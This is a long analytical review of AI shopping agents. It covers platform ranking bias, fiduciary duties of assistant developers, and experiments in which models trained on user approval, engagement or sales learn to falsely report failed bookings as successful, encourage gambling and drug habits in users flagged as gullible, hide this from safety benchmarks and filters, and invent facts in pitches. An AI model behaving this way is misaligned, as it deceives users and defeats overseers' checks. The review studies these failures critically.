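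The model also applies to repeat purchases if each item is something the person buys. Then W is the value the money would otherwise have for them, q is the chance that they still have a use for another one, and p is the chance that an offer tempts them regardless. With the numbers above, someone who on reflection wants two pairs of shoes buys five when p is 0.75, and gets a quarter of the benefit. An agent that learned from those five approved orders would infer that its user wants many shoes and suggest a sixth pair, even if it were meant to serve the user. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about a browser plug-in that re-ranks content on the user's behalf, because it too can learn only from behaviour.

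In the model, system 1 acts before system 2 can intervene, as when the next video plays by itself. Shopping usually leaves more time to reflect than scrolling does, because purchases tend to be days apart and an approval step adds a pause, although a very short one if approval takes one tap. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that inserting breaks into a moreish feed could cut use and raise welfare. The equivalent for an agent would be to wait a day before checking out.

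In the model, system 2 foresees system 1's lapses and never starts a session that it expects to regret, so the model cannot show a product leaving users worse off on average than if they had never used it. An agent could do that only if users underestimated how easily it tempts them. Many people probably do, but that is an assumption added to the model. The model also leaves out a central feature of addiction, that past consumption changes how later consumption feels, so it fits shoes and videos better than gambling or nicotine.

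### Exploitation without a plan

A user can lose money even if the agent does not aim to increase sales and its maker earns nothing from them. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulates a market in which a shopping platform and six sellers deal with an AI agent that buys for consumers. The agent weighs quality and price, but it also favours products that are near the top of the page, have badges such as "Top Pick", or have persuasive descriptions. The platform controls the ranking and the badges, and can add a decoy, an option meant to make another look better. The sellers write the descriptions and bid for prominence.

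Over 20,000 rounds of trial and error, the platform learns that ranking by bids brings in more revenue, and the sellers learn that certain wording wins more sales. Neither needs to know that the agent has biases to learn this.

Affonso measures the result as consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The baseline is a market in which the platform ranks by quality and sellers describe their products plainly. Compared with that baseline, consumer surplus fell by 27.0% when only the platform adapted, rose by 9.6% when only the sellers did, and fell by 37.1% when both did. That last fall is more than twice the 17.4% you get by adding the two separate effects.

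The sellers' tactics helped consumers at first because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on their descriptions. As long as the platform ranked by quality, good products tended to have persuasive descriptions. Once bids influenced the ranking, the seller of a poor product could buy a place at the top, where wording has the most effect, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. In a further test with fixed rankings, the sellers' tactics still helped consumers when bids counted for two-thirds of the ranking, and hurt them only when the ranking depended entirely on bids.

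Affonso calls this collusion "vertical" because the platform and the sellers operate at different levels of the market, and "tacit" because they make no agreement. The learning rule gives each of them a rough summary of recent bids and sales tactics, so Affonso's claim that neither conditions its behaviour on what the other does is slightly too strong. But they don't communicate, and competition law mostly relies on signs of coordination.

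The size of the effect depends on how biased the agent is. In the simulation, the top position adds 1.3 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price together account for only about 0.15. Affonso based these figures on tests of models from 2025, and newer ones may be less biased. With an agent that judged only quality and price, the extra harm from the combination shrank from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Even when consumers overrode half of the agent's choices, they still lost 15.1%.

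### Is the conflict itself a wrong?

Users can rarely prove that they have lost anything, so a rule that requires proof of harm would seldom apply. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues for a duty that doesn't depend on harm. Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant can be a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee or a lawyer, exercises judgment over another person's interests and owes that person loyalty.

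Lange's argument starts from the developer's control over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users can't inspect these decisions, and over months they come to rely on them. Lange accepts that this control and reliance aren't enough to make the developer a fiduciary, because employers also have discretion over their employees' interests without being fiduciaries. The deciding factor is whether the developer has undertaken to act for the user. It has in effect done so if it builds an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and so invites the user's reliance. The developer then has a duty of loyalty not to let its interest in engagement shape the product at the user's expense.

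On this account, whether a decision is wrong depends on its basis rather than its result. In Lange's example, a trustee invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds and the beneficiaries gain, because they were entitled to a judgment not influenced by her own interest.

Lange applies this to three kinds of measure. Optimising for feedback that tracks users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores track that benefit imperfectly. Relying on them is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the developer knows how they fail and doesn't fix them because doing so would reduce engagement. Optimising for engagement measures tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start. A developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for instance by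 separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If that fails too, it must stop the activity.

Suppose the maker in the worked example earns 1 on pair A and 4 on pair B, and its agent chooses A every time. Lange states the duty in two ways that give different answers here. The general statement allows developers to consider commercial factors but forbids acting on them where this "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests". By that standard the maker has done nothing wrong. But Lange later writes that a conflict of interest is a breach whether or not it causes harm, which puts the maker in breach even before the agent buys anything.

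The trustee example doesn't settle the matter, because the trustee didn't just have a conflicting interest but invested other people's money while she had it. Her case supports a duty not to act under a conflict, and a company that kept commissions out of its agent's training and rankings might say it had met that duty. Lange would answer that the company still decides what goes into the training, and makes each of those decisions under the conflict.

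The stricter version is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can read a list of commissions but can't observe w. To prove harm, the regulator would have to show that pair A was available, that the user would have preferred it, and that the agent passed it over for a higher commission. Enforcing a ban on unequal commissions requires none of this. But this argument defends the strict rule as a precaution, which is a weaker claim than Lange's that the conflict itself wrongs the user.

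Other objections concern whether the duty exists. Lange mentions the view of the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel that fiduciary duties are default contract terms, which the parties could agree to change. On this view, a user who knowingly accepted a free agent paid for by commission would have no complaint. Lange leaves this dispute open. Whether such a user could complain depends largely on what "knowingly" requires, since most shoppers can understand that a company earns commission but not how the commission affects a ranking they never see.

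Khan and Pozen criticised earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They objected that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that enforcement at such a scale is hard, and that the fiduciary label could displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people use over long periods and by proposing it as an addition to regulation. The duty would therefore cover a general-purpose assistant used for months but might not cover a shopping tool used once.

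Lange worries that engagement can't be separated from how developers train assistants, whereas a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice. A shopping agent's commission is like the adviser's, so its maker could remove that part of the conflict by charging users a flat fee instead.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) defends a similar duty but gives disclosure a larger role. If a company had received funding from payday lenders, for example, its agent would have to reveal this when a user asked about small-business loans. The buyer of pair B would learn from such disclosure that the maker earned 4 from the sale, but not that pair A existed.

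### What might keep agents loyal

Competition could discourage this, but only if customers notice the difference between agents. A rival could then win customers from a company whose agent buys pair B by offering an agent that buys pair A.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a user's agent that asks several competing platforms for recommendations. The platforms can exaggerate how well a product fits the request. If the agent keeps no record of their past honesty, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect fit and the agent can only choose at random. An agent that keeps records can discount the exaggeration, but it learns only about the platform it bought from each time. The number of purchases sufficient to guarantee that the user gains from the wider choice grows in proportion to the number of platforms, which is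 hard to reach for someone who buys running shoes once a year. In tests based on Amazon data, keeping records helped, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform. The model also assumes that the user's agent is loyal to the user.

Competition also requires that independent agents can access online shops. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a platform that controls how people use their accounts can block outside agents if negotiations fail, and that developers who expect this may invest less in building such agents.

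A loyal agent could save its user money, however. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and the sellers. The assistants earned no commission, could cancel a pre-ticked extra, and made sure that customers got a car. They cut spending by $13.70 per customer per day when sellers didn't react to them, and by $8.70 after sellers had raised their basic rates. Customers without assistants were not detectably worse off. Sellers could still stop the assistants from cancelling the extra by accepting cancellations only by phone.

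If the maker charges a subscription instead of taking payment tied to particular products, it no longer gains when its agent chooses one product over another. But it still wants users to renew, which may depend on how often they use the agent or how much they enjoy talking to it. Lange adds that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, arises under any business model because it results from training on the judgments of human raters, who reward agreement. A flat fee may also create another conflict, because the company pays for the computing power used in each search and so saves money if its agent checks three shops instead of thirty.

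Reputation works best for failures that people can see. An agent that orders the wrong size or charges the card twice will get bad reviews, but one that buys pair B may get good ones. Erickson argues that putting users first could build long-term trust even if it reduces engagement in the short term. That is more likely if someone other than the user checks the agent's choices. A consumer organisation could give an agent hundreds of shopping tasks with known best answers and publish the results. Because a company gives much the same agent to everyone, a bias found this way would probably affect the company's other customers too.

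The remaining counterargument is that agents may reduce consumption by keeping people away from shops. Someone who sends an agent to buy printer ink doesn't see the countdown timer or the "customers also bought" panel. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) offers the closest theoretical support. In its model, people who compare products themselves give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. An assistant that recommends the best two products doesn't correct this, and some people end up worse off even though their best option is on the list and has become cheaper. An agent that chooses the product for them avoids the distorted comparison.

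The model concerns the choice of a product, not the impulse to buy one, and it assumes that the agent picks what is truly best for the user. Sellers adjust, and delegation can raise some prices. Guo and colleagues also cite evidence that voice-based shopping assistants can increase spending by making information easier to find. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the same agent can lower p by running an errand out of the user's sight and raise it by sending an unprompted message about a sale.

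### When the user asks for something harmful

Even a loyal agent with no conflicts of interest would have to decide what to do when a request could harm the user who makes it. For example, a user might tell an agent to put £200 of their own money into a betting account. The request is lawful, and the user means it.

The argument from autonomy is that the agent should make the £200 betting deposit if the user asks. Adults may take risks with their own money and health, and the agent knows only part of their lives, so it may not know whether £200 is a month's entertainment or the rent. A company that refused such requests would be making millions of people's lawful decisions for them, perhaps more to protect itself from lawsuits than to protect them. The user could also make the deposit without the agent.

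Erickson discusses a user who wants advice on the best vape, and concludes that an agent should generally help while warning of the risks. It should behave "more like a trusted and responsible advisor than a moral authority", and might mention a helpline to someone who shows clear signs of a gambling problem. It should refuse only in egregious cases, which Erickson suggests identifying by whether the harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it affects others as well as the user. By these standards, a single vape warrants a warning at most, while an agent might be justified in refusing to help a user bet their family's savings in one evening.

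These examples are mostly about information, but a personal agent also acts. Placing a bet for someone is different from telling them the odds, partly because it removes the few minutes of effort during which they might have reconsidered. An agent may therefore have reason to hesitate where a chatbot would answer.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) favours an AI that asks users questions and leaves the judgment to them, rather than simply obeying or steering them. It raises concerns about nudges, which change how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. Employers use a nudge when they enrol staff in a pension plan by default, and some staff may stay in the plan only because they never read the paperwork. A default betting limit could also rely on inattention. An agent might instead ask, before making a betting deposit, whether the user meant to spend £200 this month.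 The question is easy to answer the first time, but a user who hears it before every purchase will soon ignore it.

The case changes if the user has already set a limit. Suppose a user told the agent in January never to deposit more than £50 a month, then asks it in March to deposit £200. If the agent refuses, it is applying the user's own standard, so the usual objection to paternalism, that someone else is imposing their values, is much weaker. The January instruction would come from system 2 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and it would be a higher-order goal in Crook's sense. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a related case, in which people choose an AI whose rules limit what it may do for them in order to show others that they will cooperate. Someone could accept similar limits to restrain themselves.

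But a person's judgment in January isn't always wiser than their later judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the perspective of system 2 as a starting point, and their model doesn't prove that it deserves priority. A person might set a strict limit out of guilt after one bad evening, then find two months later that it makes no sense. People can also revise the higher-order goals that Crook describes. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) treats the ability to revise an earlier direction and keep authority over what the assistant does as a matter of user control. The danger is greater if the agent has inferred the commitment, for example by treating a user's single mention of wanting to save money as a request to veto a holiday.

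A user can also easily escape a commitment that an agent enforces. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that when agents make commitments to one another, a user may be able to get out of one by shutting the agent down. The gambler can do that too, or use the betting site directly. The agent's refusal therefore mainly delays the gambler, which may be enough to stop an impulse but won't stop a determined person.

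If delay is the most an agent can offer, the user could choose its length in advance. The January instruction might say that any increase in the limit takes effect after 48 hours, while a decrease applies at once. A user who still wanted to bet £200 two days later could do so. This respects both the earlier decision and the right to change it, but it doesn't help a person whose addiction is just as strong after two days, or one who never set a limit. For them, the agent's maker has to judge how severe the harm is, and a maker that earns commission from the betting company would profit from treating every request as a free choice.

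## Training experiments: models rewarded for approval, engagement or sales

Theory can predict which direction an agent's behaviour will shift if its maker optimises a proxy such as clicks or sales, but not how large the shift will be or whether the safety training that most models receive would limit it. Researchers have tested this by training a model on a chosen reward and comparing it with the same model before training. This comparison, which usage records don't allow, shows whether the training made the model give worse advice to the same kinds of users.

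### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a message, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model produce many replies and give each a score, called the reward. They then adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely. After enough rounds, a reply the model once gave one time in a hundred can become its usual one.

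The score can come from a paid rater, a user's thumbs-up, or a reward model, a second model that predicts such judgments. Training uses only the score, so a thumbs-up for flattery has the same effect as one for a correct answer. If flattering or misleading replies score well, training strengthens them even if they turn up only occasionally.

If training mostly strengthens replies that the model already produces occasionally, earlier safety training might protect users by making harmful replies too rare to reinforce.

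### Engagement rewards on the Chai app

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test with real users of Chai, an app in which people talk to AI characters. The researchers used the app's records to train a reward model that predicted whether a user would keep talking after a given reply, and whether they would press the button for a different one. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. New users were randomly assigned to this version or to the same chatbot without the reward model.

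| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30.3% rise would take retention from 10% to about 13%, not to 40%. The paper's abstract also mentions conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in its results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

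The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Conversation length and retention are both measures of engagement, but a company would get a different product depending on which it optimised.

Because the study randomly assigned real users, it is good evidence that an engagement reward raises engagement. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone was better or worse off, so the result isn't evidence of harm. People may have stayed because the characters had become more fun. The method also chose among the chatbot's replies without retraining the chatbot itself.

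### Rewarding the approval of simulated users

Testing whether a chatbot can learn to talk real people back into gambling would be unethical and expensive, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated people in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. A second model wrote tens of thousands of opening situations, and a third played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.

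In each round of training, the researchers collected a batch of conversations and kept the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They then adjusted the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad and doesn't need two answers to the same question. They used the adjusted model to collect the next batch, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

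In the therapy setting, users discussed a habit such as gambling, over-spending, drinking or smoking, and approved of replies that supported it. The original model almost never gave such replies, but the trained model did within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wants permission to take medication from work and sell it to buy more cards. The trained model calls the plan "clever" and explains how to stop anyone noticing.

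The booking setting is closer to what a personal agent does. A user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets, and the chatbot calls a booking tool that returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a low rating to a chatbot that admits it. The trained model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it had never tried to book, or to talk the user out of the trip. The user gives the rating long before they would discover that a confirmation was false.

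Two other settings gave similar results. When users were unsure about trying something risky for the first time, such as online gambling, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of the simulated users went ahead. When users raised political topics, it learned to agree even with extreme views.

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful replies can win their approval, and in these first runs every user was gameable. The setup was also artificial in other ways, since the booking tool consistently failed and users who took the risky advice enjoyed themselves and rated the chatbot well. The researchers accept this because they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The runs show that a few rounds of the wrong reward can undo safety training, but not how many real people would give that reward.

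### How a model learns to single people out

In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues gave the therapy chatbot notes on each user from earlier conversations, like those a personal agent would keep in memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

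One might expect 98 sensible users to outvote two gameable ones. They would if the model had to treat everybody alike. Suppose a reply that encourages gambling earns a rating of 9 from a gameable user and 2 from anyone else, while a cautious reply earns 4 and 8. If p is the share of gameable users, the average ratings are:

- encourage everyone: 9p + 2(1 − p)
- caution everyone: 4p + 8(1 − p)

If a model treats all users the same, encouragement scores higher than caution only when p, the share of gameable users, is above 6/11, or about 55%. A model that can tell the groups apart does best by encouraging gameable users, which scores 9 rather than 4, and cautioning the others, which scores 8 rather than 2. A smaller p gives the training fewer examples of gameable users to learn from, but it doesn't change which behaviour scores highest for each group.

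When p is 2%, cautioning everyone gives an average rating of 7.92 and targeting the gameable users raises it to 8.02. The maker would see only what looks like a slight improvement in customer satisfaction.

A model can learn to target users from any clue that correlates with their feedback. In one variation, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to encourage people who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. Deleting sensitive facts from an agent's memory might therefore not prevent targeting if harmless-looking facts also predict which users are gameable.

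When the opening messages and notes were identical for both groups, the model could only work out who was gameable by talking to them. It was harmful in 75% of its conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of those with other users. Poor information about users made the targeting less accurate and exposed more people to the harm.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect with standard tests, because benchmark questions don't contain the clue that sets off the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy. Scores often barely changed, and the model trained with 2% gameable users matched the original model.

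When the researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the case of a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, its reasoning included the need to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This isn't conclusive evidence of what produced the advice, because a model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its answer, and the instructions in this test strongly pushed the model to explain its motives.

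### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm while keeping the reward. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model kept encouraging harmful habits. But its benchmark scores improved, so a company that relied on them would have wrongly believed the model had become safer.

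The other was to have a separate model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point harm scale. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The screening model often missed this, although its instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's errors.

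A filter removes only the high-scoring tricks it detects, so training then strengthens the ones it misses. A false booking confirmation is easy to catch by checking the record. A remark about the weather is harder to catch because it might be honest advice, and only a pattern of such remarks after failed bookings shows that it is a trick.

### Do larger models resist?

The original experiments used a small model, and the products described earlier probably run on much larger ones. Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to a version with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

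In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied model size more systematically. They trained 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with half the users gameable. Their training method compared five replies to the same message, so a very rare reply was less likely to enter the training. They measured how much more harmful each model became toward gameable users than toward others, then calculated how this difference correlated with model size, on a scale from −1 to 1.

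| Setting | Correlation between model size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on a risky first step | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models did less harm in therapy and more in the other settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist removed most of the larger models' disadvantage. The results came close to those in therapy only when the notes also described users' vulnerability openly and the users' writing style no longer revealed it. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warning signs, but also to be better at detecting users who are seeking approval.

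A general-purpose shopping agent is probably more like the advice setting. Nobody has told it to act as a therapist, and a user who wants an excuse to buy something is more likely to show it through tone than to mention a spending problem.

Safety training gave some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models that hadn't received it became about as harmful in therapy as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little harm. But the protection was hard to judge in advance. Three models that showed no targeted harm at the start differed widely in how much they showed by the end, and most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful.

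Models could earn higher rewards without doing harm. In the two advice-giving settings, replies that asked the user a question also earned higher ratings, and several larger models reached high ratings in therapy with little harmful encouragement. So training on approval can be harmless if the model learns a harmless way to please people before it learns a harmful one.

These experiments can't predict how the largest commercial models will behave, because increasing a model's size has opposite effects in different settings. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models without retraining them and found that a model's rank for manipulation in one task didn't carry over to others. A good result in a therapy test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a shopping task.

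### Competing for sales, votes and likes

A company that trains a sales agent cares less about ratings than about winning customers from competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for this kind of competition. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material.

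For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Under rejection fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred and discarded the other. Under a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had thought of each version. They then set the trained model against the original in new contests, where 50% would be a tie, and had GPT-4o check both models' texts for misconduct. These are the results for text feedback:

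| Task and model | Contests won by trained model | Misconduct measured | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
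| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging harmful acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Encouraging harmful acts | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In one post, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

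The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than these figures do. It compares a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure is a change in percentage points, from 50% of contests won to 56.3%, while the deception figure is a relative change, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. They also come from different training methods. The model that won 56.3% of contests was trained by rejection fine-tuning, and its misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, to 2.41%. Its sales rose by 12.5% in relative terms, more than twice as much.

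The abstract's election figures come from two different models. The 4.9-point gain in votes is Llama's, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are Qwen's. Only the social media figures (7.5 points more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour) all come from one model trained in one way.

That last 16.3% increase matters most for harmful use, but it is fragile because it amounts to about three extra posts in a test set of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the original model's posts three times and flagged 1.47%, 1.95% and 1.37% of them, a wider spread than the apparent increase. Llama's increase was steadier but amounted to only about four posts. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. Encouragement of harmful acts then fell by 5.7% on average, while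 misrepresentation still rose by 18.0%. The study therefore provides evidence that a sales reward can make pitches less honest, but much weaker evidence that an engagement reward promotes dangerous behaviour.

Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, which doesn't fit the idea of a bargain. A company that tracked only its sales figures would have had no reason to look for the drop in accuracy.

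El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of pitches and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This is reassuring about the simulation, but participants spent no money and were asked which description would make them more likely to buy. The simulated customers had to buy one of two products, so the experiment measures steering between sellers and can't show whether better pitches make people buy more overall.

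### Training for profit

Bargaining tests a financial reward more directly, because the researchers know the true value of every deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggle over simulated groceries such as a bag of rice. The buyer has a maximum price, the seller has a minimum price, and they exchange offers and messages for up to six rounds.

Models without any special training were already rather dishonest. When they knew both sides' price limits and the other side didn't, they scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). Misleading the other side didn't get them better prices. Training Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit got it better deals and made it less honest, under several versions of the training. When buyer and seller trained together, prices moved in the seller's favour and the total gain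 from trade fell because more negotiations ended without a deal.

The profit reward made an existing habit stronger and more effective. The same could happen to an agent that works loyally for a shopper, which may learn to deceive shops if it is rewarded for saving the shopper money.

### From simulated users to real products

Except for the Chai tests, these experiments all used a language model in place of the person who gives the reward. A simulated user approves of whatever its instructions imply, and it can't lose money or discover later that the flight doesn't exist. El and Zou point out that real people can check a claim elsewhere and punish a false one, which might weaken the effect. Results also depend on the simulator. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) cites a sales benchmark on which models' scores with two different simulated customers had a correlation of only 0.24, so a model that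 sold well to one often did poorly with the other. If personal agents come to do the buying, though, a simulated customer would be more realistic than a human one.

Language models also judged the results, and they seem to miss mild harm more often than extreme harm. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 20 posts, and GPT-4o missed four of the ten that people considered harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues noticed that their judge often didn't count encouragement to over-eat or over-spend as harmful unless it was also given a note that the user was gullible. Such a judge would undercount encouragement to excess, the kind of harmful use most likely to come from a shopping agent. Eshuijs and colleagues had people score 150 replies. Their judge ranked the replies about as well as a person would, but rated the harmful advice as milder than people did.

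At least one company has tried training a real product on user approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot partly on "Love Reactions", the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. It combined a reward for predicted hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions on live users. One version gave hearts no weight, one gave them a third of the weight of safety, and one gave them the same weight as safety. Helpfulness had the most weight in all three.

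The model version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version trained with no weight on them. Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so the increase is roughly three hearts per 10,000 messages. The model's tone also became more positive and bubbly. In Meta's internal tests, helpfulness and safety scores fell, and too much weight on hearts produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request.

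These side effects are much milder than the encouragement of drug use in Williams and colleagues' simulations. One likely reason is that the other rewards counteracted the reward for hearts, whereas Williams and colleagues mostly trained on approval alone. But Han and colleagues looked at averages across users, where targeted harm would be hardest to see. OpenAI also used thumbs-up data in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. None of this establishes how Meta trains Muse or OpenAI trains dots.

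Sellers have an even clearer reason to train models for sales. *Selling in the Wild* describes Javo, an agent trained on commercial conversations, and a plan to test it on 100 websites by measuring the revenue it adds per visitor. Outside companies can do similar training through commercial services. When El and Zou used OpenAI's service to train a version of GPT-4o mini, the service rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

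A seller could use a better reward than revenue. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found that instructing a model to sell, with no training, led it to make commitments it had no basis for. It proposes giving a sales agent credit for progress toward a sale only if the product fits the customer's needs, evidence supports the claims, and expected harm to the customer stays below a set limit. A shop can check fit and evidence against its own catalogue, but harm is harder to check because it depends on how the purchase affects the customer afterwards.

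## Simulations: what agents buy and how much they risk

Simulations give a trained model a shopping task or play money and record what it does, whereas training experiments show how a reward changes a model. Researchers build the shop, so they know which product best fits the request and can change one detail, such as a label, while keeping everything else the same. Most simulations test whose interest the agent's choice serves, and only a few test how much it spends or risks.

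### Position, labels and endorsements

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought one product for a customer with no particular requirements. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and which products carried tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because the tags were assigned at random, any effect they had on sales came from the tags themselves, not from product quality.

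The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way of analysing choices. It scores each product by adding up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews. The probability that the agent buys product j is e^(score of j) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all eight products. The table applies the estimated effects to a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

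| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |

A sponsorship label made each model slightly less likely to buy a product. But advertisers usually pay for a better position as well as a label, and in these estimates the top row helps a product more than the label hurts it. The difference is large for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 and small for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

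The "Overall Pick" tag matters more because the shop awards it. Relying on the tag can be sensible, since a real one may reflect good reviews, and the models had no information showing that these tags were assigned at random. But a shop that knows how strongly agents respond to the tag could give it to the products that earn the shop the most money.

The estimates also show how much extra an agent might pay. A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price and still sell as often to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but could raise it by only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The badge offset a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are rough because the researchers' random price changes were fairly modest, probably smaller than a doubling.

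In a simpler test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 still failed to choose the cheaper product about 9% of the time. Older models did worse. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed in over 25% of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in over 63%. Missing a 1% discount costs little, and the models made fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%.

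Telling the models to ignore position had little effect. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position effect remained. Position also mattered when the models received a ranked list of product data instead of a picture of the page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

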